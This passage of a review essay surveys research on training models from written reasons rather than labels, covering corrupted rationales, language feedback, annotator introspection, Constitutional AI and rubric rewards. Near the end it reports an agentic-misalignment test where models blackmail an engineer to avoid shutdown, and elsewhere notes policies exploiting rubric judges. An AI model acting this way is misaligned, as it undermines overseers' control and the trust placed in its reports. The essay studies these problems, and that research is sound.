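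The team trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and fine-tuned a pre-trained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000. The table shows the percentage of new mazes solved for the kind used in training and for two unfamiliar kinds.

| Model and training text | Same kind | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch, correct log | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
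| From scratch, swapped log | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct log | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped log | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Models trained from scratch did about as well with irrelevant (swapped) logs as with correct ones. When the training mazes were cave-like, models trained on swapped logs solved 89% of new cave-like mazes, against 56% for those trained on correct logs, and the advantage held with another random seed. Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped logs did worse than those trained on either kind alone, which the team takes as evidence that consistency matters more than correctness.

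The errors suggest an additional explanation. Across five kinds of maze, the model trained on correct logs produced malformed logs 36% of the time, compared with 10% for the model trained on swapped ones. A model that relies on its log can lose its place in thousands of tokens. Learning to ignore the log avoids this problem and still gives the model the extra computation.

Valmeekam and colleagues call the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped logs greatly improved the model, which solved 1.3% of the mazes before this training. But training on paths alone also greatly improved it, and did better than swapped logs on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct logs raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 points but reduced it in open caves. Most work on rationales starts from pre-trained models, so these results are more relevant to it than the from-scratch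 ones, and they provide no evidence that irrelevant reasoning is as good as correct reasoning.

### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

Long worked solutions to mathematics problems give mixed results too. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions written by another model of similar size. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then trained it on damaged versions of the solutions.

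| Training solutions | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3 | 100% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 78% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 | 67% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | none |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 | none |

The results are less clear-cut than the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, but that is a third of the gain, and random digits throughout left the model almost unable to solve anything. The order of the steps is also part of an argument's meaning, because each step depends on earlier ones. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the words after a label broke no such dependence.

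In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that wrong answers did even less harm. They collected 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and trained several models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics, training on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the gain. It even improved accuracy on the training problems, by 21.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 23.3 for correct solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organise a long solution, using knowledge they already have.

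An incorrect solution can contain a single error among many sound steps, so these experiments provide little evidence about reasons that are false throughout. The effect of errors also varies between studies. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites work by Lippmann and Yang in which solutions with wrong answers helped, but correct ones helped more. In *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025), student models improved as the share of correct training rationales rose, until performance plateaued.

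### Which parts of the text a student needs

The results are easier to reconcile if the student uses different parts of the text for different tasks. In calculation, it needs the intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that keeping only the numbers and symbols in worked solutions made little difference on tasks such as multiplication. In commonsense questions, the student needs the words that link the question to the answer. Shuffling preserves those words, but replacing all the digits in a calculation destroys the intermediate results that the next step depends on.

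Errors in the text can also carry over into the answer if the student has to write the text before answering. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that a good training solution should be both correct and one the student could plausibly have written. A student could not plausibly have written shuffled sentences, but it could have written swapped maze logs, because they follow a regular format that it can learn. This may be why the swapped logs did so little harm.

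A student that receives real rationales as input can depend more on their content. In *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), a small model that contains no language model learned to imitate the decisions of language-model agents, using encoded versions of their written analyses. The control replaced each agent's analyses with those of another agent from the same date. This lowered the score by 4.5 points when the model predicted one step at a time from recorded history. When the model had to continue from its own predictions, it scored as well with the swapped analyses as with the real ones, and 2.7 points better than with none.

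The content of explanations also matters in prompts. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested worked examples with mismatched explanations. Explanations from a different field consistently lowered accuracy. Those from other examples of the same task sometimes did only modest harm, perhaps because they still contained hints about the task.

### When length and accuracy always agree

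Most of these tasks had labels that could teach the right rule with enough data, but text should matter most when the labels can't. Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred response is longer and more accurate, by one unit on each feature. In an additive reward model like the one in the Moon-landing example, with the same step size, one training step raises the weights on length and accuracy, $w_L$ and $w_A$, from zero to 0.5 each. The weights stay equal however many such pairs follow, so the model gives a short, accurate answer a 50% chance of being preferred to a long, inaccurate one.

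Now suppose the model also has to predict the labeller's reason, and names accuracy with probability $\sigma(w_A-w_L)$, so that it tends to name the feature it weights more heavily. If the labeller writes "more accurate", the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(w_A+w_L)\;-\;\log\sigma(w_A-w_L).$$

The second term adds 0.5 to the accuracy weight and subtracts 0.5 from the length weight. The last two columns below show the model's probability of preferring the more accurate answer after one step.

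| Text beside the label | $w_L$ | $w_A$ | Accurate answer is longer | Accurate answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or filler | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| "more accurate" | 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| "accurate more" (shuffled) | 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| "more accurate", from another pair | 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| "longer" (false) | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

All five versions do equally well on pairs like those in training, so an ordinary test set would not reveal any effect of the reason. Shuffling the reason's words changes nothing only because the word "accurate" survives, and swapping reasons between pairs changes nothing only because every pair has the same reason. A researcher who ran just those two controls could wrongly conclude that the reason's meaning was irrelevant. The effect appears only when true reasons are compared with filler or false ones, on pairs where length and accuracy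 conflict.

The example assumes that the verdict and the stated reason depend on the same weights. If a model can learn to write "more accurate" using weights that don't affect its verdict, training on that text won't improve the verdict. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with agents that had to pick the odd one out among objects in a simulated room. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward couldn't show which feature mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

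Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even when it was shape or texture. In other versions of the task, explanations drawn at random from unrelated situations gave no benefit. A follow-up, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), found that single-feature explanations also steered the choices of agents that learned only from recorded experience.

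Hase and Bansal had found no such effect in their number puzzle, even when the two features were uncorrelated in training and the labels alone could have separated them. RoBERTa succeeded only when the features were uncorrelated and the explanation contained all the relevant numbers. One difference is that RoBERTa received the explanations as input, while Lampinen and colleagues' agents had to predict them. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations didn't help the agents when given as input either, and think this is because an input is easier to ignore than a target.

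These agents had no prior knowledge of language and learned from repetitive explanations generated by a program. There is less evidence for written reasons about ordinary text, but *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that models given reasons during training outperformed models trained only on labels when the training data contained misleading features.

### Controls for a substitution claim

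Suppose a team reports that 1,000 preference pairs with reasons train a model as well as 10,000 pairs with labels alone. To show that the reasons were responsible, it would need to train the same model on the 1,000 pairs in several other ways:

- **Labels alone**, with training settings and a stopping point chosen for that version.
- **Filler** of the same length, in the same position and with the same weight in the loss.
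- **Reasons from other pairs** with the same verdict but a different reason. If the verdicts differ too, the text contradicts the label, and the control tests the effect of contradictions.
- **False reasons** that are fluent, fit the pair and support the right verdict, such as "longer" in the example above.
- **The author's judgements without its reasons**, if a stronger model wrote the text. An author no stronger than the student is another option.
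- **Verdicts extracted from the text**, with the rest thrown away.

Experiments also need to account for whether the rationale's author already knew the answer. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several ways of producing reasoning for student models. Using the correct answer to repair or replace failed attempts helped, but consistently giving the author the answer made the students worse. *TraceForge* (2026) is designed to compare reasoning in the teacher's style with reasoning in the style of the student's own model family, while keeping the teacher's answer fixed.

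If the finished model reads rationales, researchers can also swap them at test time without retraining. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) did this with a classifier that matched rationales to one of eight claims, and the classifier's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. FLamE's classifier, which was barely affected when most of the meaning was removed, would have failed such a test.

The control that most directly tests whether rationales can replace labels is to extract the verdict from each critique and train a model on the verdicts alone. If this model does as well as one trained on the full critiques, the team has found another way to collect labels. The comparison should include pairs in which the stated reason conflicts with length and other likely shortcuts.

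## Studies of people giving reasons instead of ratings

Programs and language models wrote most of the rationales in the corruption experiments. People's own explanations are less tidy, take time to write, and may not give the real reasons for their judgements. The clearest evidence of how much a system can learn from them comes from games and robot tasks, where the reward is simple enough to write down.

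### How one sentence updates a reward

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which a robot collects coloured shapes. Each kind of object has a value, and the reward for a trip is the sum of the values collected. The learner has to work out these values from what a teacher says. It starts with an estimate of 0 for each value, with a standard deviation of 5.

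For each message, the learner extracts a sentiment score $\zeta$, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list $f$ of the objects the message is about. It then treats the score as a noisy measurement of those objects' values, $w$:

$$\zeta = f\cdot w + \text{noise}.$$

The noise has a variance of ½, and the learner revises its estimates by Bayesian linear regression.

Suppose the robot collects one blue square and one pink circle. If the teacher says that blue squares are good, $f$ contains only the blue square. "Good job" is about the whole trip, so $f$ gives each object a weight of one half. The table compares these two messages, each with a sentiment of 8, with the teacher's choice of this trip over one that collects nothing. Each entry is the learner's estimate and its standard deviation.

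| Feedback | Blue square | Pink circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 5.0 | 0 ± 5.0 |
| A choice of this trip over an empty one | 2.8 ± 4.1 | 2.8 ± 4.1 |
| "Good job" | 7.7 ± 3.6 | 7.7 ± 3.6 |
| "Blue squares are good" | 7.8 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 5.0 |

The choice shows only that the two values add up to more than zero, and each value still has a one-in-four chance of being negative. Praise gives a good estimate of their average but little information about how they differ. The sentence about blue squares determines one value almost exactly and leaves the estimate of the other unchanged.

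Much of that precision comes from the scale the team assumed for converting a message's tone into reward, since "good" has no fixed value in points. A sentence reliably shows which feature the person means and whether they think it is good or bad, but the size of the update is partly a guess.

### Free speech in a game

Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 people to find out how people teach when nobody tells them what form their feedback should take. In each pair, one person steered a robot for eight seconds per round without knowing what the objects were worth. The other, who could see the values, watched and then typed whatever seemed useful. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad it was.

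Each of the 104 pairs completed ten rounds. Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and comments on what the robot should have done in 6%. They used descriptions early and moved to praise as the learners improved, so without being told to, they gave the most specific information when the learners knew least.

The team then built three artificial learners.

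- The *literal* learner applies the regression above. It uses an existing sentiment program, a classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages to tell praise from description, and a list of synonyms for the colours and shapes.
- The *pragmatic* learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher mentions an object without judging it ("pink circles"), the learner counts this as approval. It also lowers the value of everything the teacher leaves out, because people tend to mention what matters.
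- The *neural* learner is a small network that predicts the objects' values directly from the message and the robot's trip. It trained on the games between people, with the true values as targets.

Another 148 people each taught one of these learners. Averaged over ten rounds, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural learner 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but unlike the artificial learners, they could see their score after each round. The pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptions. Given only descriptions replayed from the human games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal learner 40.6%.

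Teachers therefore communicate a good part of their meaning through what they don't mention. However, no learner received choices or ratings from the teacher, so the experiment can't show how many labels the speech would have replaced.

### Asking which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used what people leave out, and they did compare their method with ordinary choices. In their main task, a person picks the better of two mushrooms, compares them on each of six features, such as colour, weight and smell, and says which features mattered.

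The system assumes that any feature the person didn't mention made no difference to that choice, so it can swap those features between the two mushrooms and keep the label. For example, if a person prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and says that only the first feature mattered, the system adds a pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If the mushrooms differ in all six features and only one mattered, a single answer produces 31 extra pairs.

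With simulated users, the method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better than learning from choices alone on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from real people's written descriptions, such as "american or delta prefered".

But swapping can create false labels. Suppose a labeller gives one point for accuracy and two for brevity, and prefers a short, accurate answer to a long, inaccurate one. If the labeller mentions only accuracy, the system will swap the lengths and add a pair in which a long, accurate answer is labelled better than a short, inaccurate one, though the labeller would choose the short one by two points to one.

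Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Each person answered 30 questions. The rewards learned from their answers followed the same pattern as in the simulations. However, the researchers had given participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so everyone knew exactly why one mushroom was better. People comparing two chatbot answers rarely know their reasons that exactly.

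People who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than people who only made choices. Those who compared every feature without writing a description did take longer, which is odd, because the first group had to make the same comparisons and also write a description. They may have skipped the features they considered irrelevant, or the groups may have worked at different speeds. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in time.

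### Sentences against choices on a robot

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, had the same people teach a robot arm by two methods. The arm had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on the stove. In the choice method, a person watched two movements and picked one. In the language method, the person watched one movement and typed how to change it, for example "move farther from the stove".

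A model trained beforehand represents movements and sentences as vectors in a shared space. Adding the sentence's vector to the movement's vector gives an imaginary, improved movement, which the reward model learns to score above the original. It also learns to score the improved movement above those that other sentences would have produced, on the assumption that a person who could have asked for any change asked for the most important one. Each sentence becomes several preference pairs, and training still uses the Bradley-Terry model.

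Ten people answered 20 queries with each method, five starting with language and five with choices. On average, they rated the language method 23.9% higher in surveys and spent 11.3% less time on each query, including typing. With language, they watched one movement per query instead of two, so typing probably used up much of the time saved by watching less. Nine people considered the language method time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but eight found choices convenient, compared with six for language.

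Every five queries, participants rated the movement that scored highest under the reward learned so far. These ratings were significantly higher overall for language, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth queries. Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the team could measure the accuracy of the learned reward only with simulated users. In those tests, the language method's predictions approached the simulated user's preferences faster. The paper's accuracy figures of 84.9% and 82.9% measure how often the pre-trained model correctly matched a sentence to the difference between two movements, not the accuracy of the learned reward.

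For that pre-training, the team collected 321 movements and 496 sentences for this one kitchen task, though many of the sentences were paraphrases by a language model. Reducing the number of queries by a few per person justifies this effort only if many people go on to use the robot. Current language models already understand most feedback about text, so a chatbot developer could skip much of this pre-training.

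### How HelpSteer3 collected its reasons

Annotators gave reasons on a larger scale for HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques in several reward-model experiments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions went to people with software engineering experience. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and each justified their choice in 10 to 50 words.

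Writing a justification of 10 to 50 words takes much less time than reading the conversation and the two responses being compared. Together, these average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, which takes about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Typing the justification at 40 words a minute takes 15 to 75 seconds. On these assumptions, it adds at most about 30% to the reading time, and makes up for that if it cuts the number of items needed by a factor of 1.3. The actual project took much longer per item, because annotators also rated each response on five scales and wrote another 50 to 250 words about each one.

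The guidelines banned vague statements and phrases such as "I think that", and required every justification to begin by stating which response was better and by how much. A model trained on the raw text therefore receives the preference label along with the reason.

The reported agreement between annotators is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the team calculated it after filtering out disagreement. For each pair of responses, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the pair looks like a clear win for the second response, although two of the five annotators preferred the first.

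Disagreement can be common even among careful annotators. For the creative-writing test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 items and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed.

The same paper says that asking for reasons makes annotators more careful and their labels more reliable. That is plausible, but HelpSteer3 can't confirm it because all of its annotators had to give reasons. A proper test would randomly assign some annotators to give only labels, then compare both groups' unfiltered labels with those of an expert panel. HelpSteer3's annotators also gave their reasons after choosing, and annotators who have to name their criteria first might choose differently.

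### Reasons that follow the instructions

The reasons annotators give also depend on what the guidelines tell them to look for. In HelpSteer3, 49.4% of the justifications contained a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 31.2% contained one related to length or detail. For programming questions, 38.0% contained a word related to length or detail. The team thinks this share was higher because the guidelines told those annotators to check whether the code had enough comments.

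*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, reports that only 5.9% of justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views. It interprets this as a sign that the guidance kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators who know that style shouldn't count have a reason not to mention it, so the figures can't show that style rarely influenced them.

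Results from models trained on HelpSteer3 cast some doubt on whether annotators' written reasons fully explain their choices. The guidelines let annotators use length only to break ties. Yet a reward model trained on the English comparisons picked the better of two concise answers 84.6% of the time, and only 59.8% of the time when the worse answer was long. Longer answers may have been better more often in the training data, or length may have influenced annotators more than they acknowledged, and we can't tell which from their written reasons.

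### Whether people know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known argument that people don't know their reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed experiments in which people didn't realise what had influenced their behaviour, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people who explain a choice mostly infer what could plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

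In one of their experiments, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and the reasons they gave were based on differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

Critics replied that the theory never defined which mental processes were supposedly inaccessible. A reanalysis of one of the supporting experiments found that people had some access to the causes of their judgements. Other psychologists defended what people say while working on a task, as opposed to explanations given afterwards. For annotation, this suggests collecting comments as people read instead of asking for a justification at the end.

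Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran a more direct test in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants pointed out the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

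*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants had still not detected 70% of the swaps after the experiment ended. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which can't have been their reasons for the original choice. Others mentioned features missing from the photograph in their hands, which suggests that they were remembering the face they had chosen.

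Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges this with measurements of pupil size and behaviour, which suggest that some people detect a swap without reporting it. Forgetting alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the effect, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

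### Swapping an annotator's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with preference annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Four times per person, it was the response the person had rejected.

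Annotators failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. The justifications they wrote for swapped responses were similar in length and timing to the genuine ones. One person had picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said Lucifer *is* a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate". Other justifications still matched the original choice, so some people remembered what they had liked without noticing the text had changed.

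Swaps were easy to miss, partly because the justification page showed only one response, so people couldn't compare it with the other. Many of the pairs were also probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Real annotation projects don't swap responses and could keep both on the screen. The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often they give false reasons for their actual choices.

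Replacing human reasons with machine-written ones doesn't avoid the problem. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But some of the models that objected were only checking their earlier text. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer gave no reasoning for its choice, it accepted the wrong attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter stated the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, most models gave in over 90% of the time.

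Labels are open to the same doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled view of a difficult or unfamiliar question and construct one when asked. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators from the data reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Asking only for a choice doesn't avoid the limits of introspection, because the person may have chosen for a poor reason that nobody recorded.

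Written reasons make labels easier to check in one respect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the difference. Their explanations might reveal it, even if they know little about their own mental processes.

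### Causes of a choice and good reasons for it

A reason can be good to train on even if it did not cause the judgement. Suppose the labeller in the Moon-landing example picks answer A because it is short, then looks for a justification and writes that B has the wrong year. This is a false account of the choice, but B does have the wrong year, and a developer would want the model to learn to avoid such errors.

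Even an accurate reason for a choice can be a bad one to train a model on. The stockings' position did influence the shoppers, and a shopper with perfect introspection would have said "because it was on the right". Training on reasons like that could teach a model to prefer whichever answer comes last, regardless of quality.

The same distinction applies to the earlier labeller who always picks the longer response but writes "more accurate" as the reason. A learner that relies on this false reason predicts the labeller's choices badly, because it chooses the more accurate response even when the labeller picked the less accurate one. If the aim is accurate answers, however, those choices are correct, and using the false reason has corrected bad labels.

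On matters of taste, such as how fast a robot should move near its owner or how sad a story should be, the only correct answer is what the person wants. The reason they state therefore needs to match their real one, at least roughly. If someone asks for slower movements but was really bothered by how close the robot came, a robot that follows the stated reason will slow down and keep coming too close.

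Developers can check a factual reason against the response itself, since an incorrect year is an error whether or not the labeller cared about it. To check a claim about taste, they can ask the labeller to judge a new pair that separates the stated reason from other likely reasons for their choice. Peng and colleagues' method generates such pairs by swapping the features the labeller didn't mention, but it assumes how the labeller would judge them. A project could show a sample of these pairs to the people who gave the reasons, which would require one more label per pair.

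## Developers' results from training on written principles and their reasons

A model can use a written principle, such as "put accuracy before friendliness", to produce training data for any number of items. It can choose between two responses to produce a preference label, rewrite a response to produce a demonstration, or grade one to produce a score. Training then uses this data in the usual way. Each item still needs a judgement, but the model makes it by applying the principle, so people don't have to.

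### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was an early user of this approach. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant, in four steps, to be harmless without human labels on harm. They wrote 16 short principles for revising responses and another 16 for comparing them. One of the principles for comparing responses was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

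1. *Critique and revision.* A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output. It criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. Its critique called this an invasion of privacy, and its revision advised against the idea. The team repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts.
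2. *Imitation.* A pre-trained model learns to produce the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
3. *Comparison.* The resulting model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model reads them with one of the principles, and the probabilities it gives to the two options become the label.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* A reward model learns from these 182,831 labels and from 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The assistant then trains against it.

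The principles replaced every harmlessness label and none of the helpfulness labels, so people still made about 43% of the comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on written principles significantly more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer explained objections to evasive answers. The people who supplied the older labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so some of the advantage comes from the change in instructions.

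Smaller models produced less harmful revisions if they first wrote a critique of their response, but critiques made no noticeable difference in large models and were often inaccurate. The large models' revisions improved because of the instruction to remove harmful content, which states a principle without giving a reason.

Asking the comparing model to reason before choosing made its labels too extreme. Its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the label's probability close to 0 or 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label trains the two rewards toward a gap of 4.6 points, while a 60% label trains them toward a gap of only 0.4. The team got the best results by limiting these labels to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, reasoning made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

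Training on labels made from principles also led to over-optimisation. After too much training, the assistant scolded users or added stock phrases telling them they were valued. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Reasoning over written rules

An assistant trained this way never has to state a principle, because it learns only from the resulting revisions and rewards. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024) trains a reasoning model to think through the relevant safety rules before it answers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a reasoning model receives written specifications for different safety categories and writes out its reasoning, which becomes training data.

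The training prompts left out the policy, so the model had to learn its contents, as in Ye and Benton's context distillation. Reinforcement learning followed this imitation stage, and according to the survey the method outperformed earlier ones. The survey also cites a comparison in which models trained on simple reasoning were about as safe as those trained on more elaborate reasoning.

*STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version with a final dataset of only about 1,000 examples. Its team wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, stating an objective and the rules for responding. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then wrote reasoning and answers with the matching policy in its prompt. Nobody had to label individual answers by hand, but the examples depend on DeepSeek-R1's existing ability to apply a policy.

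### Criteria for each prompt

Safety policies apply to many prompts at once. Medical questions differ too much for that, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training prompt its own rubric. A language model wrote the rubric after reading a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

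$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150 because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total of 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends the full 780 units and meets no other criterion. It would earn 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, whereas checking only the final dose would give it zero.

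In another version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table gives scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training signal | Score (%) |
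|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Turning the reference answer into criteria added 4.2 points over reference-based scoring, and this is the fairest comparison because both methods use a reference answer. Rubrics made without a reference answer beat reference-based scoring by only 0.3 points, too little to support the paper's claim of a significant lead. Experts now supply reference answers instead of labels, and each answer takes longer to write than a label.

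A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In this setting, principles written once were too vague to replace judgements on individual items. The rubrics also did better than a model's unaided scores, but none of the baselines used human preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels rubrics could save.

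A policy could also learn to satisfy a rubric, or the model that applies it, without giving better answers. Ye and Benton's grader with rubrics soon gave nearly every story a high score. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that exploited its weaknesses would have scored well on both. Exploitation is a less likely explanation for their results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Rubrics improved on direct scoring by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of the gain is therefore real, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the rest came from exploiting the judge.

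Rubrics can also supplement a check for correct answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalised unsound steps in mathematical solutions with correct answers. Those results support the claim that text is useful in addition to labels.

### Teaching Claude why

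Rubrics and constitutions describe a good response. Anthropic's later work also tries to teach models why such a response is good. This work began with a test called agentic misalignment, in which a model acts as an agent in a fictional organisation and can reach its goal or avoid shutdown by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training examples meant to prevent this behaviour.

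| Training examples | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas; the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas; the AI behaves well and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma; the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the 15% set showed an AI declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test. To get more ethical reasoning, the team added instructions to the prompt while generating responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to follow established rules. It removed these instructions before training. The result improved from 15% to 3%, and the team got similar results when it cut all the datasets to 8,000 examples.

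However, the added instructions changed what the AI said and did as well as how it justified itself. For example, in one response generated with them, it also planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The experiment has no version with mismatched reasons or with neutral text of equal length, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of better behaviour.

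Training on the advice examples achieved the same result as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with 1/28 as many tokens. It did so even though the user faces the ethical choice in these examples and the AI only gives advice. To make each example, Claude wrote a scenario and an answer based on part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values Claude should have. It then reread that part and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this rewrite, the rate of unethical actions was 19%.

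Kutasov and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that reasons matter more than actions. The 19% figure complicates this interpretation, because the unrewritten answers were also advice from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and so presumably gave reasons too. If so, including reasons is not enough, and their quality matters a great deal.

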